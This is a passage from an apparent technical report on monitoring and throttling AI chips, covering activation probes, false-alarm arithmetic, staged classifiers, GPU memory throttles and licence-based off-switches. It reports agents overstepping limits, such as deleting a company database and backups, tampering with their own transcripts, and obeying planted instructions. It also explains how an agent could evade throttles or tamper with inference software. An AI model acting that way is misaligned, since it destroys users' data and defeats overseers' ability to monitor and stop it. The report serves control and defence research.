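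Experiments that test the link between the signal and the harm would give better grounds for trusting a monitor when it raises no alarm. Researchers could train a model until a harmful behaviour became routine, then check whether the signal disappeared while the behaviour continued. They could also suppress the signal and see whether the model could still carry out the behaviour. If it could, the behaviour would not depend on what the monitor measures.

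### What activations add to the text

Gao sets out a limit that applies to every activation monitor. A model with fixed weights calculates its activations from its input, so the same input always gives the same activations. Let O be everything an observer can see at the time of monitoring, A = f(O) the activations, and Y the fact to be predicted, such as whether an agent will follow a malicious instruction. Then:

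I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is how much someone who already knows O would learn about Y from A. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h(A) that uses the activations can be written as h(f(O)), which uses only the visible information. An observer with the full input, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could therefore do at least as well as any probe.

The text determines a probe's score, but an observer with only the text would have to run the whole model again to reproduce it. The probe avoids that extra computation, which matters because real observers have limited computing power. A smaller text classifier might find the same pattern in a different way, but it might need far more training data. In two of Gao's four test settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor improved detection.

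A successful probe does not prove that the activations hold a secret intention absent from the input and the model's weights, though probe results are often interpreted that way. To justify the extra hardware, a developer would need to compare the probe with a good text monitor that has the same information at the same moment.

The premise that the observer sees everything can also fail. Gao requires anyone making a claim about a monitor to state which inputs the observer lacks. For example, a text monitor may not see a hidden system prompt or an image, although both affect the activations. An undeclared update or a bit-flipping attack could also make the weights differ from the ones the observer expects. Choosing the next token at random hides nothing from the observer, because the chosen token becomes part of the visible text.

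For on-chip monitoring, the most important exception is probably a falsified transcript. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for instance, tampered with some of their transcripts. Activations on the chip come from the input the model actually processed, even if the transcript a reviewer sees has been altered. This is a stronger reason to read activations in hardware than the idea that they contain hidden thoughts.

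A developer that has kept a model's weights and an accurate record of an input can run the model on that input again and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences. Real incidents of misbehaviour could then serve as test cases for new probes, even if no probe was running at the time.

### How much understanding a trigger needs

One view is that partial signals are already good enough to trigger throttling or shutdown. A smoke detector works by detecting particles in the air, without understanding fires, and a monitor that catches some dangerous behaviour is better than none if its mistakes do little harm. Ma and Forzani's gradual throttle is meant for this kind of uncertainty, and Google already uses imperfect probes on Gemini. The main danger is that operators might take the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety and relax their other checks.

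The opposing view is that automatic shutdown needs more understanding than researchers yet have. A human reviewer who sees the word "fake" can read the transcript to work out whether the model is committing fraud or has noticed it. A circuit that acts alone has to make that distinction correctly from the signal, and still do so after every update. The evidence on intent and coverage supports this caution.

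The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different responses. A probe tested on a particular model and behaviour could justify slowing that model while a person investigates. The same probe would be a poor basis for stopping a chip without review, or for leaving an agent unsupervised when it detects nothing.

Supporters of a tripwire should become more doubtful if, in replays of real incidents, probes detected no more misbehaviour than a good text monitor with an accurate transcript and the same false-alarm limit. They should also reconsider if routine misbehaviour regularly left no trace in the signals they planned to use.

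Sceptics of automatic shutdown should become more confident in it if a monitor with thresholds fixed in advance caught unstaged misbehaviour, with few false alarms, on several successive models. They would also need evidence that suppressing the monitored signal leaves the model unable to carry out the harm. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that such suppression experiments are possible for multi-step reasoning, but not yet for a dangerous behaviour that a chip would need to stop.

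## Deciding when a score justifies intervention

The operator has to choose how high a probe's score must rise before the hardware reacts, and how strongly the hardware should react. Even an accurate probe can make a poor trigger, because harmful tasks are rare and a probe on a busy chip has a huge number of chances to be wrong.

### Thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that score above it. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

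A monitor can have a good AUROC and still detect poorly at the threshold an operator needs, as the TERMon tests showed. Suppose 92 of 100 harmless cases score lower than every harmful case, and the other 8 score higher than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, the threshold has to sit among those 8 high scores, so the monitor detects no harmful cases.

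The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, largely determines how many of the alarms are correct. It does not affect the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an operator runs a million tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 80% of the harmful tasks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

True alarms: 10 × 0.8 = 8

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

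Share of alarms that are correct: 8 ÷ 1,008 ≈ 0.8%

If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm, the time OpenAI allows for its most severe ones, they would need about 504 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

Catching more of the harmful tasks would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 10, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, a monitor that catches 8 of the 10 could raise only 8 false alarms a day, or about one per 125,000 harmless tasks.

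Whether 125 false alarms for each true one is too many depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues used for their Gemini probes puts a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, so the larger weight on false alarms doesn't mean that a single false alarm counts for more than a single missed attack. In the example above, one missed attack is a tenth of all harmful tasks and adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the total. One false alarm is a millionth of the harmless tasks and adds 50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

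### Repeated checks

The example assumes one check per task. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times, and each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, this grows quickly:

| Checks per task | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
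| 20 | 64.2% |

A false-alarm rate means little without the alarm unit, which is the item on which the operator counts one alarm, such as a token, a request or a whole task.

A chip that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly raise an alarm during a harmless task of 10,000 tokens. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of such tasks, it could wrongly flag only about one token in ten million.

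Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, because the tokens share most of their context. Gao points out that if each of a task's n tokens has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from p, if all the false alarms occur together, to n × p (up to 100%), if they never do. With p at 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, the range is 0.1% to 100%. An operator can't calculate the task rate from the token rate, so they have to measure it on whole tasks.

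Repeated checks also raise the detection rate, because the monitor has more than one chance to catch a harmful task. This helps most when the harm lasts for many tokens. If a harmful action takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token task, a monitor that checks every token has 20 chances to detect it and 9,980 chances to raise a false alarm.

### Alarm tests on AI agents

Gao tested whether probes with a high AUROC make good alarms. The hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Just after the agent read such an instruction, the monitors predicted whether it would obey.

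The agent attempted each case up to ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged any harmless attempt in a case, and a detection if it flagged any harmful one. Some cases included both kinds of attempt and count in both columns of the table. Gao set the thresholds in advance on separate tasks, aiming for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
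|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Average activations | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, the highest of the four. But at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 harmful cases and raised no false alarms, because its threshold was higher than every score in the test.

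The other three monitors exceeded the 10% limit, with false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20%. Chance probably doesn't explain the excess. For the monitor using last-token activations, Gao calculates that so many false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled the ones used to set the threshold.

The false alarm rate also varied by type of task. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Only users who did that kind of work would have had false alarms.

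These results come from a small test of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao planned for at least 40 harmful cases but got 38. Gao describes the ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. With one attempt per case and new thresholds, the text monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.8% at the 10% setting and caught 64% of the harmful cases, but there were only 14.

Probes did better on two other tasks. At the 5% setting, monitors that combined activations with text detected 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of the requests that a model would refuse, with false-alarm rates below 3%. Their AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935, not much higher than the 0.922 of the monitor that detected nothing.

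Gao also trained a refusal probe to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection much worse, so the method is not dependable. Still, the 10% result shows that a developer who picks the probe with the highest AUROC may pick the wrong one.

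### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator can set the threshold at the highest score the monitor gives to a sample of harmless cases. But a small sample may by chance contain no high-scoring cases, which would make the threshold too low.

Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. A threshold below t would give a false-alarm rate above 5%. If the operator uses the highest score from m independent harmless cases, the threshold falls below t only if all m cases do. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability is:

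0.95ᵐ

To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the operator needs this probability to be at most 5%:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 cases. With 58, the probability of setting the threshold too low would still be 5.1%.

A larger sample allows a less extreme threshold. With 100 harmless cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao set no threshold.

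Stricter limits need far more data:

| False-alarm limit | Minimum number of harmless cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 125,000 | About 374,500 |

Each case has to be a separate instance of the unit by which the operator counts alarms. If alarms are counted per task, 59 tokens from one conversation count as a single case. The sample also has to come from the same kind of work the monitor will be used on, a condition that appears to have failed on AgentDojo. The calculation covers only false alarms, so a threshold that no harmful task ever reaches would pass.

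An operator could collect 374,500 harmless tasks from ordinary traffic, but would first have to be confident that they were harmless. It would also have to rerun them whenever a new model or probe changed the scores.

### Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

The simplest rule raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses this rule and suggests that the alarm could stop the model from generating text, call a stronger checker, or bring in a person. The rule is easy to build into a circuit, but like taking the maximum, it reacts to a single stray score.

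A monitor can require more evidence before intervening by averaging scores over a window, as some of the Gemini probes do, or by waiting until the score has stayed high for several tokens in a row. It can also use two thresholds, as a thermostat does, imposing a limit when the score rises above the higher one and lifting it only when the score falls below the lower one. This prevents the chip from repeatedly imposing and lifting the limit when the score hovers around one threshold.

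Take a run of 12 tokens with these scores:

0.20, 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.88, 0.75, 0.83, 0.78, 0.40

| Rule | Tokens at which the chip is slowed |
|---|---|
| Score above 0.8 | 2, 6–8, 10 |
| Average of the last three scores above 0.8 | 7–10 |
| Last three scores all above 0.8 | 8 |
| On above 0.8, off below 0.5 | 2, 6–11 |

Averaging and persistence both ignore the isolated spike at token 2, but they react to the real rise one or two tokens later. The two-threshold rule reacts to the spike but stays on through the small dips at tokens 9 and 11. A chip could combine the rules, for example by requiring a high average to start throttling and a much lower one to end it.

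The best window length depends on the behaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic developed to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens and found that much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, they replaced the window with a moving average, so the monitor stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

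Smoothing can't fix a probe that is consistently wrong. If it scores a security lesson as an attack, the score may stay high for the whole lesson, and every rule in the table will then raise an alarm.

### Staged screening

A second check can remove many false alarms if its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the example of a million tasks, suppose a second classifier examines only the 1,008 flagged tasks. It also detects 80% of harmful cases and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's:

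True alarms: 8 × 0.8 = 6.4

False alarms: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

About 86% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 0.8%. But overall detection would drop from 80% to 64%, because the second classifier can't recover a case the first one missed. If both classifiers made the same mistakes, the second would remove no false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues built a staged system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every conversation as the model writes its response. If the score is high enough, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. Because a high probe score only triggers this second check, the probe can be oversensitive. The team found that the probe agreed less with a language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed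 with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone.

In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the system with three earlier designs and shows the compute each uses relative to the oldest. The team defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

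| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole conversation | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

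The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but less conclusive. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers hired to break the system found one serious vulnerability, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. At the rate for the two-language-model system, the same number of attempts would have produced only about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding one does not show that the final system is harder to break. Testers also faced partly different questions and rewards in different rounds.

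A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a commercial service, but it amounts to 500 refusals per million requests. Although some of these were presumably correct, the rate is more than 60 times the one-in-125,000 limit in the example.

In a different product, a second stage let more harmful cases through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. A language model first decides quickly whether to block an action. If it decides to block, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the second stage increased the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action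 as one the user had agreed to.

That second stage kept about 89% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. It would reduce the 1,008 alarms in the example to about 7 correct alarms and 47 false ones, so 13% would be correct. The 13% figure is probably more realistic than 86%, because two classifiers reading the same conversation rarely make fully independent mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to decide when their system consults a language model. The system flags requests that score above the upper threshold, leaves those below the lower one unflagged, and consults the language model only about those in between. On a chip, a score above the upper threshold could trigger a response immediately, even if an attacker had cut the connection to the language model.

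The probe is the easier stage to put in hardware, although Anthropic's version reads every layer of the model and did worse when it read fewer. The second stage needs a whole language model, which would have to run on a separate chip or in an isolated partition. The connection between the stages would then need as much protection as the throttle. The delay should not usually be a serious problem. A separate safety classifier takes 50 to 90 milliseconds, during which a user receiving 50 tokens a second would get fewer than five more.

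### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak alarm can still justify a cheap response. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, B the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding if it isn't. The response is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a harmful task would do 1,000 units of damage, and p is the probability that the task is harmful. Slowing the chip would prevent half of that damage, but would do 1 unit of damage if the alarm were false. Stopping the chip would prevent all of it, but a false alarm would then do 200 units of damage by interrupting everyone else's work. Slowing is worthwhile if p is above 1 ÷ 501, or 0.2%. Compared with slowing, stopping prevents another 500 units of damage if the task is harmful and does another 199 if it isn't, so it is better only if p is above 199 ÷ 699,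 or 28%.

With these invented costs, a single alarm from the probe (0.8%) or an alarm confirmed by a second stage like the one in Claude Code (13%) would justify slowing the chip but not stopping it. An alarm confirmed by a fully independent classifier (86%) would justify stopping it.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Limitation if the alarm is correct | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
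| Log the activity | Storage, and some loss of privacy | Does not prevent the harm | One high score |
| Slow the task | Delay for the user and anyone sharing the chip | Fast or brief harm may still happen | A score that stays high |
| Pause for review | Staff time and a stalled task | Depends on a reviewer who judges correctly | Agreement between different monitors |
| Stop the chip | Lost work and interrupted users | The agent may also be running elsewhere | Near-certainty of severe harm |

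The benefit of throttling depends on how long the harm takes. At the strongest throttling Ma and Forzani simulated, a task runs at about a fifth of its normal speed. A harmful task that would have taken 10 minutes takes 50, which leaves time for a 30-minute review, but a 10-second task still finishes in 50 seconds, too soon for that review.

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of graded responses in software. When a classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is present.

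The mild initial response matters because each session is checked many times. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a harmless session with 200 independently checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. Anthropic says a false alarm usually causes only one retry.

A response this mild would be harder to implement on a chip. Claude Code's classifier checks a proposed action before it happens, so it can block that action without affecting anything else. A circuit that slows matrix multiplication can't give the agent an explanation of what it did wrong or an alternative to try. It would work better as a backstop for when an agent keeps triggering alarms or has disabled the software that would normally block it.

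### Relying on human reviewers

Pausing for review only helps if the reviewer notices the harm. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

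Anthropic was testing its own product, in an artificial environment where the testers had nothing of their own at risk. The testers were also approving routine requests, whereas security analysts investigate alarms. But if more than 99% of alarms are false, as in the example of a million tasks, analysts could get into a similar habit of dismissing them. Filtering out false alarms before they reach analysts may therefore improve the analysts' judgement as well as save time.

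### Alarms on a shared chip

A monitor may raise an alarm about one user's request, but a response that acts on the whole chip affects everyone using it. If 200 users share a chip and each harmless task has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of their tasks triggers an alarm is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If any alarm stopped the chip, false alarms would interrupt almost one in five such groups of harmless tasks. The 1,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example could interrupt as many as 199,000 other tasks. An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose to stop the chip.

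Ma and Forzani consider a full shutdown suitable only when a threat is certain and severe. Throttling does less damage but, like a shutdown, it also affects requests that aren't under suspicion. If 200 users' requests are in the same batch, slowing the chip delays all of them.

A fairer response would be to move the suspect request out of the batch and onto a separate chip, which the operator could throttle or stop without affecting anyone else. But the inference software controls the batches, and an agent might tamper with it. The hardware could give the software a short time to move the request, and throttle the whole chip if the software didn't do so. The monitor would need a reliable way to check that the request had moved.

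## How a chip would throttle or shut down

The most detailed designs for throttling an AI chip restrict its supply of data rather than its arithmetic units. Two other designs stop the chip completely, one when its permission to run expires and the other when it receives a command.

### Memory inside a GPU

A GPU contains many cores, each with its own arithmetic units. To multiply matrices, the cores need a constant supply of numbers, which reach them through three main levels of memory. DRAM, the main memory, is the largest and slowest and holds the model's weights. The L2 cache, which all the cores share, is smaller and faster and keeps copies of recently used data. Shared memory is a small, fast workspace inside each core. An interconnect carries data between the cores and the L2 cache.

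Ma and Forzani simulated ten ways of restricting this system and chose four. They wanted throttles that slow AI sharply, get steadily stronger at deeper settings and need little new circuitry. They decided against throttling the arithmetic units because that would mean redesigning the inside of each core and slow other programs more.

### The four throttles

One throttle shrinks the L2 cache. The cache consists of many sets, each with 16 slots called ways. Data from a given address always goes to the same set, but can occupy any of its ways. The throttle closes some of the ways to new data. At the deepest setting only 2 of the 16 stay open, so the cores have to go back to main memory more often. Each of the cache's 40 banks stores a mask for each of eight levels of throttling:

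16 ways × 8 levels × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops

A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit. The Princeton paper gives 5,120 as the number of flip-flops per level, but its formula already includes all eight levels.

Another throttle delays every request on its way from the cores to the L2 cache. Each bank needs a 256-bit buffer to hold a request and an 11-bit counter to time a delay of up to 1,600 clock cycles:

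(256 + 11) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops

This figure may be too low. A buffer with room for one request can't accept another until the delay ends, so a long delay would also restrict the flow of data and slow prefill severely. In the simulation, prefill hardly slowed, which suggests that the simulated buffers let many requests wait at once. If a new request could reach every bank in every cycle, the buffers would have to hold up to 16 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A large chip could fit that, but the added hardware would no longer be negligible.

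The L2 cache can also send its responses less often. In this design, a counter in each bank issues one credit every few cycles, up to a maximum interval of eight, and each response uses up a credit. The circuit needs a 3-bit counter, one bit for the credit and a 256-bit buffer:

(3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400 flip-flops

The remaining throttle acts inside the cores. Shared memory has 32 banks, and normally all of them can respond in the same cycle. Additional logic groups the banks and lets only one bank in each group respond at a time. At the deepest setting, only four banks respond per cycle. This takes extra logic gates but no flip-flops. The idea comes from an undergraduate thesis by a member of the Princeton group. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, built a version in RTL, a detailed description of a circuit that engineers can test before manufacture.

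Together the four throttles need 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors each, that is less than 800,000 transistors, or about 0.001% of the 80 billion in an H100.

### How much the throttles slow a model

Ma and Forzani tested the throttles on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. They ran matrix multiplications like those in prefill and decode, and cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or made the delay eight times as long. The table includes slowing the interconnect's clock, which they decided not to develop.

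| Throttle at its deepest setting | Loss of performance in prefill | Loss of performance in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer L2 ways | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| Slower interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |

Performance here means 1 divided by the running time, so a loss of 80% makes a task take five times as long.

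Prefill and decode react differently because they use memory differently. In prefill, many cores reuse the same data, so a small cache forces them to fetch it repeatedly, but they have plenty of other work to do while they wait for a delayed request. In decode, the cores reuse little data and have little arithmetic to do while they wait, so every delay holds them up.

A throttle aimed at the wrong phase therefore achieves very little. Suppose a request normally takes 2 seconds of prefill and 18 seconds of decode:

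| Throttle | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 18.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Fewer L2 ways | 10.0 s | 18.6 s | 28.6 s |
| Longer L2 delay | 2.1 s | 90.0 s | 92.1 s |

A smaller cache would barely affect an agent that writes long chains of reasoning, and the delay would have little effect on one that mostly reads documents.

A throttle's effect also depends on the amount of work in a batch. Ma and Forzani varied the number of rows in the matrix, which depends on the length of the input in prefill and on the number of simultaneous requests in decode. The delay worked best on small matrices, and the other three throttles worked best on large ones. The changeover came between 512 and 1,024 rows. A chip that throttled automatically would have to measure its current workload or apply throttles for both phases.

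Lowering clock speeds would be simpler, since GPUs already have circuits for it. Ma and Forzani set this option aside because it slows every kind of program. Administrators can also usually change a GPU's clock speeds through software, so a secure version would need a control that software couldn't reach.

The group estimated the effect on whole models by adding up the running times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The results followed the same pattern. In decode, the L2 delay affected attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, much less than the other operations. This made little difference in the simulations, where attention was a small part of the total and contexts were at most 4,096 tokens long. But attention takes longer as the context grows. If the delay slowed everything except attention fivefold, decode would take 4.6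 times as long when attention normally takes up 10% of decode time, but only 2.6 times as long when it takes up 60%. The throttle might therefore be weakest against agents working on very long tasks.

### How quickly the slowdown takes effect

Each throttle changes level in a single clock cycle, but the model takes longer to settle at its new speed. The table converts the simulated settling times for prefill into microseconds, using the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz.

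| Throttle | Cycles to settle at the deepest setting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer shared-memory ports | About 5,000 | 3.5 microseconds |
| Fewer L2 responses | 5,000–7,000 | 3.5–5 microseconds |
| Fewer L2 ways | About 80,000 | 57 microseconds |

The paper gives the last of these as about 50 milliseconds, which is almost a thousand times too long and probably a slip in the units:

80,000 ÷ 1,410,000,000 per second ≈ 0.000057 seconds

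Shrinking the cache takes longest to take effect because the throttle doesn't delete data already in the closed ways. The cores can keep using that data until new data has replaced the rest of their working set. Performance also fluctuates more afterwards than with the other throttles.

The group could not measure a settling time for the L2 delay in decode. The cores kept issuing instructions at a similar rate after the cut, and the lost time showed up as a long tail at the end of each operation.

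Even 57 microseconds is only about 1/350 of the time between tokens for a language model generating 50 tokens a second.

### Combining throttles

Two throttles together don't always slow a model as much as their separate effects would suggest. If each one doubles the running time and they act independently, both together should quadruple it. Ma and Forzani compare the actual result with this expectation:

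score = log((T_both × T_normal) ÷ (T₁ × T₂))

T stands for running time. If the two throttles together make a task take five times as long, the score is log(1.25), which is positive, so the throttles reinforce each other. If the task takes three times as long, the score is negative and their effects overlap. The paper's formula uses performance instead of running time, which would reverse the signs the paper describes.

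Most pairs of restrictions had overlapping effects, because once one resource is the bottleneck, restricting another makes less difference. But some pairs reinforced each other. In prefill, a smaller L2 cache strongly reinforced the effect of slower main memory, because the cores had to use main memory more often. In decode, lowering main memory's clock speed worked well with narrowing its data connection. These pairs all restrict main memory, which none of the group's four throttles does, so building them would need additional circuits.

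### Other work on the chip

Ma and Forzani also tested six programs that don't involve language models, including scientific simulations, graphics and format conversion. The three L2 throttles slowed these programs far less than the language-model workload they were aimed at. Restricting shared memory was also fairly selective, though it noticeably slowed one physics simulation that relies on it. Switching off cores slowed almost every program.

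These programs were standard Nvidia samples with default settings, so the throttles might slow heavier scientific work more. The throttles also distinguish only between types of computation. If an agent used the GPU to guess passwords, a throttle that spared non-AI programs might well spare that one too.

Restricting shared memory has the advantage that a chip could apply it to only some cores. This would help if the suspect task had its own cores, but not if its request was in a batch with many others, because each core would then be working for several users at once.

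A further complication is that large models run on many chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is "no single plug to pull". When chips split each layer between them, they all have to wait for the slowest, so throttling one would slow the whole group. But the software could then move the model to other chips, unless the trigger reached those too.

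### Whether new software could recover the speed

Ma and Forzani argue that a model could not get around a throttle by rewriting its own code. Their simulations used highly optimised routines that already divide the work evenly among the cores. A throttled resource becomes the main bottleneck, so they expect better software to help only marginally. They would count it as a success if the model switched to a simpler version of itself to regain speed.

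The simulations did not test rewritten routines. They divided matrices into blocks of a fixed size that works well on a range of normal hardware, but a different size might suit a chip with its cache cut to an eighth. Compressing the model would also reduce the amount of data moved, and the model might lose little of its ability.

Their own results give a stronger reason for doubt. The same L2 delay reduced performance by 80% on a matrix with 128 rows but by only 3% on one with 4,096, so the slowdown can depend heavily on how software organises its work. An agent writing a single reply could not easily exploit this, because it needs each token before it can produce the next. A large group of agents, like the 1,200 or so in the Hugging Face incident, might recover much of their combined output by sharing larger batches. Throttling for both phases at once would make this harder.

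A fair test would let engineers retune the software for each throttled setting and measure how much speed they regained. Until somebody does this, the 80% loss applies only to software that hasn't been retuned.

### Whether a slower model is safer

The case for throttling depends on somebody using the extra time. Let T be how long a harmful task would still need at full speed when the throttle starts, and R how long it takes someone to step in and stop it. At full speed, the person arrives too late if T is less than R. With a fivefold slowdown, the task needs 5T, so throttling turns failure into success only if:

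R ÷ 5 < T < R

If the response takes 30 minutes, throttling an agent to a fifth of its normal speed keeps a task from finishing only if the task has between 6 and 30 minutes left to run at full speed. Shorter tasks finish anyway, and longer ones would have been stopped without the throttle. Throttling can still limit the damage from longer tasks, because the agent gets through only 6 minutes' worth of work in those 30 minutes.

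The real slowdown is usually less than fivefold, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for websites, programs and other computers. If f is the share of the time that the model itself is running, the whole task takes this many times as long:

(1 − f) + 5f

If throttling made a chip run five times slower, an agent that spends half its time waiting would take 3 times as long to finish a task, and one that spends 90% of its time waiting would take only 1.4 times as long. An agent could also start a program on an ordinary processor, where throttling the GPU would have no effect.

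Some harm happens too fast for throttling to prevent it. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command also wiped the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. The deletion took nine seconds, and a fivefold slowdown would have stretched that to 45 at most. Sending the command took no unusual ability, so a weaker model could have done the same damage.

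In such cases, taking away the agent's access would be more useful. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. But it runs in software, so its resistance to a capable agent depends on the kind of protection that Ma and Forzani distrust.

The Hugging Face intrusion was much slower, lasting 4.5 days according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. If the agents had been computing the whole time, throttling from the start would have stretched the intrusion to more than three weeks.

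Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, about two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. This supports making a throttle automatic, so that it takes effect even if staff ignore the alert. But a throttle would only have postponed the breach unless someone used the extra time to act on the warnings.

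### An off-switch that needs fresh permission

A chip could instead stop whenever its permission to run expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by the researcher James Petrie, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Every block works independently:

1. It generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
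3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is permanently wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each licence works for only one nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

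Each block performs a simple, essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. An attacker who disabled one block would gain nothing, since thousands of others would still have to approve. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

Petrie designed the off-switch to stop people from using stolen or smuggled chips, which may be offline and in an unknown place. Nobody can reliably send a stop command to such a chip, but an authoriser can withhold its next licence. The switch therefore responds slowly to misbehaviour. If licences last a day, a chip could run for up to 24 hours after the authoriser decides to stop it.

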